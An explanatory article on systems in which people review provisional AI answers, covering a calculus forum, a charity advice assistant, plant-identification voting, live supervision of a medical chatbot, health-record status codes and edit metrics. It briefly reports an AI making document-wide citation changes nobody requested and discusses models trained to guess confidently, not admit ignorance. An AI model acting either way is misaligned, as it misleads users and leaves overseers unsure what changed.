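# Provisional AI answers revised by people: how the systems work and whether revision improves results

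## What is a provisional AI answer?

A provisional AI answer is one that an AI system gives or stores before any person has checked it, marked to show that it may still change. In most recent systems, the answer comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text which words are likely to follow which. People then confirm the answer, correct it, comment on it or vote on it. The evidence is mixed on whether the result is better than the original answer, or better than what a person would have written without AI.

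Suppose a student asks on a calculus course forum whether an infinite series must have a finite sum if its terms shrink to zero. Within seconds, an AI answers yes, explaining that the amounts being added soon become negligible. The forum labels this answer "not yet reviewed". An hour later, an instructor replaces it with the correct answer, which is no. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink to zero, but the running total eventually passes any given number. The forum then changes the label to "reviewed and corrected".

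The nine o'clock text is the *first version*, the AI's answer before any person changed it. The instructor is the *reviewer*, which means anyone who checks, edits, rates or comments on a first version. A *revision* is any change the reviewer makes to the answer that readers get, whether by rewriting it, adding to it or withdrawing it. The *status* is the label that shows how far review has got. The status and the text can change separately. If the AI had been right, the instructor would have changed only the label.

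Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, describe a similar forum at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. They trained a small language model further on 2,588 past questions and answers from a Calculus I course and deployed it on the course forum in autumn 2025. Its reply appeared almost as soon as a student posted, labelled as the model's. The instructor reviewed each reply within 24 hours, and endorsed 26.3% of them, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%. The instructor explained that edits were rare because repairing a model's answer often took more effort than adding to it or writing a new one.

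### Drafts, disclaimers and self-correction

A private draft, which a person can edit before readers see it, is one of three arrangements that look similar to a provisional AI answer. *Oversight in Action* (2024) describes a course forum where an instructor used short commands to get replies from a language model and could edit them before students saw them. When one student hit an error while setting up Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, the instructor picked a command that made the reply look as if a helpful anonymous classmate had written it. A student reading that post had no reason to think that an AI had written it or that it was open to change.

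A provisional answer can be hard to distinguish from a private draft. Some systems store the AI's text with a status and show it only to a reviewer until the reviewer approves it (*hold-then-release*). That text still counts as a provisional answer because the system keeps it as a first version awaiting a decision. At EPFL, the asker sees the first version at once and review follows (*publish-then-review*).

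A final answer with a disclaimer is also different from a provisional answer. Chatbots commonly warn that their answers may contain mistakes, but the same warning appears on every answer, right or wrong. Nobody is due to check the answer, and the warning won't be updated. An answer's provisional status, by contrast, depends on whether that particular answer has been checked.

An AI may also go back over its own work. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims. But ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the result shows why a second automatic pass might help. Such a pass is not review, because no person has looked at the text. The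 first version is the text that remains after the program's last pass, however many it makes.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

People who work on language models call a model's plausible falsehoods "hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

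Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when the model learns the patterns in its text. It can learn spelling this way, but not birthdays, which follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, when half are true and half are random errors. They prove that after this first stage, a model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them, apart from correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the model can only guess when sorting and will be wrong half the time. Doubling that rate gives one, so nearly every such birthday the model produces will be wrong. The model also does badly on facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training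 text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead. But according to Kalai and colleagues, most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than a model that admits it doesn't know. The birthday and dissertation trials date from May 2025, and a newer model, or one that searches the web, may well get both right. The argument about scoring still applies to any model whose developers train it to do well on such tests.

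Good prose is no evidence that a provisional answer is correct. Five calculus instructors judged the EPFL model's replies to 150 test questions and rated 75.3% fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. They noted that the model's errors were typically subtle and that a student working alone might not notice them.

Publish-then-review accepts that risk in return for speed. Students at EPFL posted heavily at weekends, when instructors are less available, and 69.5% of the 105 forum users who answered a survey agreed that immediate answers saved them time. In the same survey, 39% said they trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them. The instructor later deleted nearly half of the model's answers. Barghorn and colleagues report that most of the deleted replies were technically correct but too complicated, or answered a different question from the one the student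 meant, so the deletion rate is not an error rate. Still, deleting a bad reply doesn't help a student who has already used it in homework and handed it in.

Wrong answers can have more serious consequences outside the classroom. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts how lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases, which they had believed to be real. Hold-then-release would have added a check before the filing, but the lawyers would have had to wait for the answer. Which design is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the asker compared with a late one.

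### Earthquakes and heart traces

Seismologists have long faced this choice. The United States Geological Survey publishes a catalogue of earthquakes in which every entry has a status, and USGS's *ComCat Event Terms* lists "automatic", "reviewed" and "deleted" as the typical values. Automatic entries come straight from processing systems, and no human has verified or altered them. A human has looked at each reviewed entry, though this may mean anything from a quick validity check to a careful reanalysis. Tsunamis show most clearly why early publication matters. Warning centres calculate a preliminary magnitude and location as soon as they have enough data, then replace them with better estimates later. For earthquakes above a threshold magnitude, USGS's *National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC)* aims to release information within 20 minutes. By contrast, analysts at the International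 Seismological Centre (ISC), which compiles a worldwide bulletin, review events about 24 months behind real time. A program selects the events they review. It never selects those below magnitude 2.5, so their entries stay unreviewed permanently and are flagged as such.

Medicine offers a closer parallel, because the automatic result is a written interpretation. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and computers have been reading ECGs since the 1950s. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, puts the number of computer readings in the United States at over 100 million a year. According to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), a machine introduced in 1982 was the first to produce a full reading at the bedside, in less than ten seconds. GE Medical Systems' *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2006), a filing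 with the American regulator, the FDA, describes the program's output as "an initial automated interpretation" that the physician then confirms, edits or deletes. The manual page *Unconfirmed Reports* explains that a hospital can set GE's MAC 5000 recorder to print the word "Unconfirmed" until a physician confirms the reading. The hospital can also choose to print the reviewer's name instead, in which case the only sign of an unreviewed reading is a missing name. Three American cardiology bodies, in a joint statement titled *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), concluded that physicians must still read over and confirm computer-based ECGs.

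One reason is that the physician has information the program lacks. GE Healthcare's guide points out that a computer cannot consider the whole clinical picture, and cites a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks in which the first emergency-room ECG was normal in 30,759. Better reading of those ECGs alone would not have detected the heart attacks. Likewise, the calculus instructor may be able to tell from a student's clumsy question what the student has misunderstood.

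When a hospital keeps both the first version and the final report, researchers can count what reviewers change. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the two versions for 159,630 ECGs from one Los Angeles hospital. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the automatic reports. The share was 42.2% in 2011–12, 47.6% in 2015–16 and 18.4% in 2023.

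Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a modification, so rephrasing a report counts the same as deleting a diagnosis of heart attack. The 31.3% figure therefore doesn't measure the program's error rate or the share of reports that review improved. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The more experienced group may have caught more errors or just had firmer views about wording, and a count of changes can't show which. Reviewers can also let a wrong reading stand, as experiments on misread ECGs show.

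### The two baselines

Testing whether revision helped requires comparing the revised answer with the answer that would have been used otherwise. That could be the AI's first answer, unrevised (*AI alone*), or the answer of a person who responds to the same question without seeing any AI output (the *unaided human*).

Suppose that on 100 questions a person working alone gets 70 right, the AI alone gets 90, and the person revising the AI's answers gets 80. Revision then produces ten more right answers than having the person write every answer from scratch, but ten fewer than publishing the AI's answers untouched, and it adds the work of a review. If instead the person alone gets 90 and the AI alone gets 70, with the revised answers still at 80, revision adds ten right answers to the AI's total, but the person would have done better without seeing the AI's answers. The comparison with the AI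 alone therefore helps show whether review is worth doing, and the comparison with the unaided person helps show whether the AI's answer is worth starting from. A study with only one of these baselines can report a success where the other would have shown a failure.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), a medium-sized gain. But the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older, non-generative systems and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23. It called the comparison with people alone "human augmentation"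 and the comparison with the better of the two "human-AI synergy".

These averages should be read with caution because the studies behind them differ enormously in task and method, and revising a finished answer is only one of the ways their participants worked with AI. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Perhaps the most important limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone, so for most of them there is no way to tell whether people should have left the AI's answer as it was.

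In the EPFL study, the calculus instructors rated the model's answer as good as or better than the course instructor's unaided answer on 36% of the 150 test questions. None of the study's six research questions is about how the revised answers compare with the model's original answers or the instructor's.

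## How are systems that revise AI answers built?

On the EPFL forum, students read the AI's answer before the instructor does. An advice charity may prefer the opposite order, and an app that names plants from photographs may have no instructor at all. Anyone who designs such a system has to settle five questions:

1. Who sees the first version, the asker or only a reviewer?
2. What triggers a review? Reviewers might check every answer, a random sample, answers on which the model has low confidence, or answers that a reader has queried or rated badly.
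3. Who writes the revision, a person or the AI working from a person's comments?
4. What makes an answer final?
5. What happens if no reviewer comes?

Checking every answer is the safest policy if there are enough reviewers. The EPFL instructor managed this in autumn 2025, when students asked an average of 8.65 questions a day. But Barghorn and colleagues report that the course drew nearly 700 questions during three weeks of exam preparation. If each answer took five minutes to review, checking them all would take almost three hours a day, including weekends.

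When there are too few reviewers to check every answer, only some can be selected for review. Reviewers can check a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, but errors outside the sample remain. They can also check answers that readers query or rate badly, but this relies on readers noticing a problem, and the EPFL model's errors were typically subtle.

Another program could choose which answers a person reviews. Barghorn and colleagues had a second language model grade the 150 test answers that the calculus instructors had graded. In 4% of cases, it marked an answer fully correct when the instructors had judged it incorrect. Barghorn and colleagues call such large disagreements rare, but the instructors judged only about 13% of the answers incorrect, so the second model marked roughly a third of the incorrect answers as fully correct. A forum that sent its instructor only the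 answers this model flagged would have left those errors uncorrected. The grader was a small model, and a stronger one might catch more.

### Publish first, review later

Each paragraph and exercise in EPFL's online calculus notes has its own discussion space. When a student posts a question there, a program sorts it by type, such as a request for a hint or a request to check a result. An AI model then answers using instructions for that type, which the instructor can adjust.

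When the instructor comments on an answer, students can see both the AI's original text and what the instructor thought it lacked. Of the 54 students who left written remarks in the course survey, about 30% said they liked getting a quick answer that the instructor would later confirm.

This pattern protects students from being stuck, but it saved the instructor only some of the writing. The instructor left only about a quarter of the model's replies unchanged. The rest needed either a comment or, where the model's answer was unsatisfactory, the instructor's own answer. Comments took less work than full replies, and the instructor said that the model's answer gave a useful baseline, which left time to add a deeper point.

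A correction that takes 24 hours can come too late for a student with work due, and questions at EPFL came in bursts just before homework and quiz deadlines. Classmates can also read the exchange, and those who see a wrong answer before the instructor deletes it have no particular reason to check back. If the instructor never reviews the answer, it stays posted under the model's name.

### Hold the answer until someone approves it

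Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free help with problems such as debt and welfare benefits. Trainee advisers message a supervisor when they have a difficult case. As demand grew, supervisors couldn't keep up, so a group of branches in Greater Manchester built Caddy, an AI assistant that drafts answers for supervisors to check. The government's AI unit, i.AI, later joined the project.

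Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, an account of a talk given in March 2025, describes how Caddy works. An adviser types a question into the office chat program. Caddy searches trusted sources, which at first were only two websites, one run by the government and one by Citizens Advice. It writes an answer with links and sends it to a supervisor, who can add to it in a text box and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer with any additions and explains it to the client. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments but not the answer, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

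A bad answer therefore has to get past both a supervisor and an adviser before it can harm a client. The arrangement also determines who is responsible for the advice. British organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice. In *Building Caddy* (2025), published by SCVO, the umbrella body for Scottish charities, a speaker for the project says that Caddy itself gives no advice, because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every response.

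The government's archived page *Caddy* reports that, in initial results from a randomised controlled trial, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and generating, checking and returning an answer took about four minutes. Stanford Law School's account gives the previous response time as ten minutes and calls the change a 50% reduction, though a drop from ten minutes to four is 60%. The four-minute figure measures how long the adviser waits and doesn't show how much of the supervisor's day is spent reviewing.

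The 80% is based on supervisors' own approvals, so it isn't an accuracy rate, though Stanford Law School also treats it as one. A wrong answer counts as correct if a supervisor approves it. To find out how often this happens, an independent expert would have to check a sample of the approved answers.

The trial's other two results have a similar weakness. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report feeling confident in their advice and, according to the government page, 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues. But UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, a trade news report on the trial, says they were 1.5 times more likely to *say* they could resolve them. If that wording is right, both results measure what advisers believed, and their confidence could have risen without their advice getting better. Since the control group worked without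 Caddy, the trial also can't show whether the supervisors' review improved on Caddy's original answers.

Supervisors still limit how quickly Caddy can help advisers. They have to read every answer, and when they reject one, the adviser still needs help. Some rejections resulted from vague questions, and others from specialised benefit or debt cases that the two websites didn't cover well. If no supervisor is free, the adviser gets nothing from Caddy and the client waits.

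Some advisers have asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice is considering this for experienced staff. It also hopes to build a bank of vetted answers that need no further review, which might eventually support a chatbot for the public. SCVO reports plans to automate answers that are consistently correct, although the speaker defended the supervisor's check as vital for now. Removing the check for some answers would shorten the queue and may be reasonable for simple questions. But a vetted answer about a welfare benefit may become wrong when the rules change, so someone would have to keep reviewing the bank.

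### Let users vote

Millions of people post photographs of plants and animals online to find out what they are, and there aren't nearly enough botanists and zoologists to check each one. Some identification sites let users vote instead. iNaturalist, where users identify one another's sightings with help from AI suggestions, gives an example in iNaturalist's *How do Identifications Work?*

One user posts a photograph of a beetle and labels it "Insects". The site gives it the status "Needs ID". A second user narrows the label to the ladybird family. The first user then picks a species, the three-banded ladybird, but a third user picks the seven-spotted ladybird. The label falls back to the ladybird family, because that is the most precise name consistent with everyone's choices. Two more users then choose the seven-spotted ladybird. The seven-spotted ladybird now has three of the four votes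 for a species, more than the required two-thirds, so the label changes to that species and the status to "Research Grade".

iNaturalist gives every user's vote the same weight. Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app with more than six million users, gives more weight to people who have identified more species. When a user photographs a plant, the app's AI model proposes possible species and shows similar pictures for comparison. The user accepts a proposal or names another species, and other users can then vote.

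Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, set out how the app counts these votes. Each user has a score, n, for the number of species they have identified correctly, as judged by the current labels. A species counts as one if the user identified it in their own photographs, but only a tenth if they did so just by voting on other people's. The weight of the user's vote is then

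w = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

A newcomer's vote has a weight of 0.74. The weight passes 2 for a user with eight species, and is about 3.8 with 25 species and about 8.2 with 100. The species with the most total weight becomes the plant's label. The label counts as valid if that weight is at least 2 and at least 70% of the weight of all votes on the plant. Since the labels depend on users' weights and the weights depend on the labels, the program recalculates each in turn until both stop changing.

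Suppose the AI proposes that a plant is wild carrot, and three newcomers agree. Their combined weight is 2.2 and nobody has disagreed, so the label is valid. Then a user who has identified 25 species votes for hemlock, which is poisonous. Hemlock now has more weight than wild carrot, so the label changes. But hemlock has only 63% of the total weight, so the new label isn't valid. If that user had identified 100 species, hemlock would have had 79%, and the new label would have been valid immediately.

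Voting protects against one person's mistake, and each vote takes a volunteer only a few seconds. But each observation gets few votes on average. Lefort and colleagues studied 6.7 million plant observations from south-western Europe, which had received 9 million votes, or about 1.3 per observation, including the photographer's own vote. More than a third of the 823,251 users voted only once.

Requiring at least two votes would leave many of these plants without an accepted name. Pl@ntNet avoids this by letting any user whose weight exceeds 2 validate a label alone. Other users can overturn the label later, but until then it depends on one person. On iNaturalist, an observation with a date, a location and a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism stays "Needs ID" until it reaches Research Grade or users vote it down to "Casual", according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality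 Assessment*. An observation that nobody reviews therefore stays correctly marked as needing identification.

A more serious weakness is that the votes may not be independent. If the three newcomers who agreed with the AI in the wild carrot example knew little about plants and simply accepted its proposal, the label still rests only on the AI's opinion. iNaturalist puts an icon next to any identification that a user picked from the AI's suggestions. But as iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion* points out, some users already know the species and pick the suggestion only to save typing. The icon doesn't distinguish them from users who are following the AI, so there is no fair way to discount the copied votes.

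Lefort and colleagues also explored giving the AI a vote. They hoped it would correct mistakes by non-experts without overruling botanists. The AI's vote could help when users have looked at the plant for themselves, but if they have copied the AI's suggestion, its opinion counts twice.

Voting on a name also works badly when the observation itself is faulty. In an experiment on its own accuracy, iNaturalist found two wrong Research Grade observations that combined photographs of unrelated subjects, so no single species name could be right for either. iNaturalist estimated that it held about 350,000 such observations and added a separate check for users to mark them.

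### Have the AI rewrite from comments

Correcting a paragraph of advice takes more work than choosing a different name from a list. Someone may have to cut one sentence, qualify another and write the new text, which the EPFL instructor rarely found worth the effort. Alternatively, the reviewer can say what is wrong and leave the rewriting to the AI.

*Oversight in Action* describes something close to this at the University of Auckland, although the instructor was working on private drafts. Typing "#reply" under a student's question produced a draft from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. For general programming questions, the instructor often tried this without further guidance, then usually deleted the draft and ran the command again with more specific instructions. For the student who was stuck on Git, the instructor told the model to begin with the likely cause, write for a beginner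 and keep Git separate from GitHub, a website that hosts code. If a new draft was still unsatisfactory, the instructor often deleted most of it and wrote the answer by hand.

The instructor published 95 answers that had begun as AI drafts, and more than half needed fewer than ten edits, mostly deletions. This suggests that the drafts usually contained what was needed but were too long. But the count covers only drafts that the instructor adopted, so it leaves out the work of reading, rejecting and rerunning the others. It can also overstate how much correction the drafts needed, because the instructor sometimes generated a draft only to reply under the same anonymous name as before, and then replaced the text with a sentence of their own.

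Rewriting by AI saves the most effort when a short comment can fix a long answer. When the answer itself is short, writing it by hand may be quicker, as the Auckland instructor sometimes found. The instructor could also search old forum posts and course documents and tell the model which to use as background, but going back to the list to choose different ones after a bad draft took time.

A rewritten answer also needs its own review, because a model that corrects one sentence as asked may introduce a mistake in the next. If the system carries over the label "reviewed" from the previous version, readers will think someone has checked text that nobody has read. The Auckland instructor avoided this by reading each new draft before publishing it. Checking a new draft is harder when many people comment on the same answer, as in Collaborative Notes on the social network X, because their comments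 may conflict and the AI then has to choose between them.

### Watching the AI as it works

In each of these patterns, the reviewer starts after the AI finishes its answer. A physician can instead watch a medical chatbot's conversation as it happens. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) tests this arrangement with AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. One hundred adults with new, non-emergency complaints described their symptoms to AMIE by text before an appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A physician watched each chat through a video call with screen-sharing.

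The physician was to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would be harmed, if the AI significantly distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, but with so few chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, using AMIE before each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period would have led to about 43 stops.

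The stopping rules protect patients from danger during the chat, but they don't test whether the AI is right. AMIE ranked possible diagnoses for each patient. The diagnosis in the patient's records eight weeks later was in AMIE's top seven in 90% of cases, but in first place in only 56%. A ranked list made before any physical examination will sometimes put the wrong diagnosis first, and the physician could watch this happen and have no reason to stop the chat.

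The patient's own doctor corrected the AI's account, using a transcript and a summary received before the appointment. Doctors told the researchers that this let them spend the visit verifying information instead of gathering it. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the visits went better or faster than they would have without AMIE. The design used two physicians for each patient, one of them for the full length of the chat. That may be a sensible precaution in a first study with real patients, but it would be an expensive way to run a clinic. Google has also tested a version called g-AMIE, in which the physician reviews the AI's work afterwards and can choose when to do it.

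The five designs compare as follows:

| Pattern and example | Who sees the first version? | What triggers review? | Who writes the revision? | What makes the answer final? | What if no reviewer comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish-then-review (EPFL forum) | The student and classmates, at once | Every answer | The instructor | The instructor's decision to endorse, edit, comment or delete | The answer stays up under the model's name |
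| Hold-then-release (Caddy) | Only the supervisor | Every answer | The supervisor | The supervisor's approval | The adviser gets no answer from Caddy |
| Voting to a status (Pl@ntNet) | The person who took the photograph, at once | A user's decision to vote | Voters, by choosing a species | Nothing: later votes can overturn a valid label | The label isn't valid unless the photographer has enough weight |
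| AI rewriting from comments (Auckland forum) | Only the instructor | Every draft | The AI, following the instructor's guidance | The instructor's decision to publish | The student gets no AI answer |
| Live supervision (AMIE) | The patient and the physician, at the same time | Every chat | Nobody during the chat, though the physician can stop it | No approval step: the patient's doctor checks the account at the visit | Not applicable: a physician watches every chat |

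## How are revisions recorded, and how are they used again?

Whichever design a system uses, its operators can measure the effect of review only if they keep the AI's original answer. In the calculus example, the instructor replaced a wrong answer about infinite series. If the forum had overwritten the AI's text, a researcher who later read the correct answer couldn't tell whether the AI or the instructor had written it. Developers would also have lost an example they could use to train a better model.

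### What a record should hold

The forum could store the correction as follows, with made-up details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Must an infinite series have a finite sum if its terms shrink to zero? |
| First version (locked) | "Yes. The amounts being added soon become negligible." |
| Model and prompt | Course model 1.3; instructions for concept questions, version 7 |
| First shown | 14 October, 9:00 |
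| Reviewer | Course instructor |
| Time of review | 14 October, 10:00 |
| Change | New answer: "No. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink to zero, but the running total passes any given number." |
| Reason | Factual error |
| Evidence | 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8. Longer groups keep adding more than 1/2 without end. |
| Status | From "not yet reviewed" to "reviewed and corrected" |
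| Earlier readers | The student who asked and 11 classmates |

Locking the first version stops later edits from altering it. The record includes the model and prompt versions because both can change during a course. If errors become rarer in November, the record shows whether the improvement followed a new model or new instructions. The forum can use the list of earlier readers to notify them of the correction.

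The forum should also record each answer that the instructor approves without changing. Otherwise, an approved answer looks the same as one that nobody has opened.

### The status codes hospitals use

The most developed vocabulary for the status field comes from medicine. HL7, an international body that sets standards for exchanging health records, requires every diagnostic report in its FHIR standard to carry a status. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* gives the reason: diagnostic services routinely issue provisional reports and sometimes withdraw reports they have already released. HL7's *Diagnostic Report Status* defines 11 codes:

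| Code | Meaning | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The report exists but has no content yet | Wait |
| Partial | The content may be incomplete or unverified | Treat it with caution |
| Preliminary (a type of partial) | Verified early results are available, but some results aren't final | Use the early results and expect more |
| Modified (a type of partial) | Someone changed the report before it became final | Discard the earlier copy and keep waiting |
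| Final | The report is complete and an authorised person has verified it | Rely on it |
| Amended | Someone changed the report after it became final | Read the new version |
| Corrected (a type of amended) | The change fixed an error | Reconsider decisions based on the old version |
| Appended (a type of amended) | The change added content and left the old content alone | Read the addition |
| Cancelled | Nobody started or completed the test | Expect no result |
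| Entered in error | The service withdrew a final report that should never have existed | Ignore it and check whether anyone acted on it |
| Unknown | The sending system doesn't know which code applies | Ask the sender |

"Preliminary" here covers only early results that someone has verified, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. An AI reading that no physician has checked is "partial", and a hospital that labelled it "preliminary" would wrongly imply that someone had verified it.

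The difference between "corrected" and "appended" matters most to someone who has already acted on the report. Suppose a radiologist finds no fracture on an X-ray and issues a final report, and a doctor sends the patient home. If the radiologist then notices a fracture, the doctor knows from the "corrected" status to call the patient back. If the radiologist only adds a comparison with an older X-ray, the doctor can see from the "appended" status that the original finding stands.

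HL7's *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft for reports on scans, does not keep this distinction. It uses "amended" for additions and leaves "corrected" and "appended" for a possible later document. A doctor who sees only "amended" has to compare the two versions to find out whether the radiologist fixed a mistake. HL7's *Resource DiagnosticReport*, part of the draft for the next version of FHIR, adds an optional field for the reason behind a status and lets a report link to the one it replaces or amends.

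When a laboratory withdraws a report, HL7 Europe recommends changing its status to "entered in error" and replacing the text with a notice of the withdrawal. Giving a reason is optional. The notice protects readers, but a laboratory that wants to learn from the mistake also needs a copy of the old text and a note of what went wrong.

### Marking what an AI wrote

None of the 11 codes shows whether an AI wrote the report. A "final" report may be a physician's own work or an AI's text that a physician approved. HL7 covers authorship in a separate, newer guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*. HL7 has put a version to ballot, but the working copy still carries a warning that it is not an authorised publication.

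The guide's simplest tool is the tag AIAST, which means that an AI influenced the content. A hospital can attach it to a whole record or to a single item, such as one diagnosis. The tag doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the content, so the ballot version adds more specific codes. AIRPT marks content that an AI reported, and CLINAST_AIRPT marks AI-reported content that a clinician has reviewed and asserted. A computer's heart reading could start as "partial" with the tag AIRPT, and become "final" with the tag CLINAST_AIRPT once a cardiologist approved it. These codes may change, because HL7 has refined the guide's terminology since the ballot.

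A hospital that wants more detail can attach a record of the model's version, the prompt, the patient data supplied to the model and the person who verified the output. HL7 has done something similar for part of the guide. One record, dated 15 September 2025, lists GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, as the author of a set of codes and John F. Moehrke as HL7's verifier. Naming a verifier shows who took responsibility for the output but not whether that person changed it.

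HL7 warns that a stored prompt may contain patient data and needs protection. It also suggests that recording every step of the process may not be justified once a new system is past its early use.

### Counting the changes

When a system keeps both versions of an answer, a program can measure the difference between them. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *Retention* is the share of the original that remains in the revised version. Both measures can use letters, words or sentences as the unit.

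Suppose an AI writes, "It is safe to take these two drugs together." One reviewer changes "safe" to "unsafe". The edit distance is one word, and eight of the nine original words remain, so retention is 89%. Another reviewer rewrites the sentence as "You can safely combine both medicines." The edit distance is nine (six replacements and three deletions), and none of the original words remain, so retention is zero.

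The one-word edit reversed the advice, while the complete rewrite left it unchanged. We can't tell from the edit distances which reviewer was right. The first reviewer's edit distance is one whether or not the drugs interact dangerously. If they do, the edit may have prevented serious harm, but if they don't, it has frightened a patient away from a useful treatment.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort. The first reviewer may have spent half an hour looking up the drugs before changing one word, and if another reviewer looked them up and changed nothing, the edit distance would be zero.

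### A climate assessment

Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, measured retention in a much longer text. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists used Google's Gemini model to write a report on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic. Gemini drafted an outline, which the scientists edited, and then expanded it into a full draft. The scientists revised the draft section by section, often by telling Gemini what to change. They produced 104 versions, including the outline.

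A draft sentence counted as retained if the final version had a sentence on the same theme. By this measure, the scientists kept 81 of the outline's 82 sentences (98.8%) and 123 of the report draft's 131 (93.9%). Buck and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the AI's drafts were good.

But a sentence can count as retained when only its theme survives. The AI had written that scientists agreed that the circulation was weakening and that human influence was a significant cause. The final report says only that several lines of evidence suggest the circulation "may have weakened" since the mid-twentieth century. The AI's sentence counts as retained because both sentences are about weakening, even though the scientists contradicted it. The change was almost certainly an improvement, since researchers still disagree about the evidence.

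The other most consequential correction concerned confidence. Buck and colleagues say the scientists lowered the confidence level from "medium" to "low" for the claim that humans had caused the weakening. But the sentences they print show that the scientists also changed the claim itself. The AI's "medium" applied to whether the circulation had weakened at all since pre-industrial times, and the scientists' "low" to whether human influence alone explained a long-term decline. This correction also counts as retention.

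Retention also doesn't account for what a draft leaves out. The scientists added evidence, missing from the AI's draft, that the circulation had been more stable than researchers previously thought. Buck and colleagues measure such additions separately as *intervention*, the share of final sentences with no counterpart in the draft. It was 58.3%, or 168 of the report's 288 sentences. Intervention shows how much the scientists added, but not whether the new sentences were correct or necessary.

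The scientists logged about 46.5 hours in total and estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200. Eight of the 13 thought the report was a solid foundation that needed only minor polishing. These were the authors' own judgements, and no group wrote a report without AI for comparison. The high retention may also partly reflect the AI's influence over what the scientists chose to cover. Of the scientists, 31% agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

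The study also shows why it can be hard to say who made a change. The AI carried out about 80% of the revisions, usually on a scientist's instructions. Gemini estimated that only about 25% of the content of the revisions came from the AI, though Buck and colleagues caution that this estimate is hard to validate. In one case, a scientist gave the AI the exact text of a section on risks to insert. The AI inserted it but also renumbered the citations throughout the document, which nobody had requested. A useful record would therefore list who decided on a change separately from who carried it out, and flag any change that nobody requested.

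### Turning edits into training data

Developers can use a first answer and its revision to improve the model. They can train it to produce the revised answer when given the question, or train it on both answers to favour the revision, so that it also learns what to avoid. The model learns very little from a single pair, but thousands of pairs may reveal mistakes that it makes repeatedly.

A system can also learn a reviewer's preferences without retraining the model. Most of the Auckland instructor's edits to AI drafts were deletions. A program that detected this pattern could add "keep it short" to the instructions for the next draft. A colleague might prefer long explanations, so the program would have to store preferences separately for each reviewer.

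Whether people edited an answer does not reliably show whether it was wrong. In the climate report, the scientists removed a claim that the draft covered knowledge up to "late 2023, early 2024", a time span the AI had invented. They also deleted the word "crucial", dropped a comparison of the currents to a conveyor belt and changed "pivotal" to "important". If a model were trained on all these edits without their reasons, the training data would not show that the invented dates were a more serious fault than the word "pivotal".

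The EPFL instructor's deletions raise the same problem. Most of the deleted replies were technically correct, so training that treated them all as errors could steer the model away from correct mathematics.

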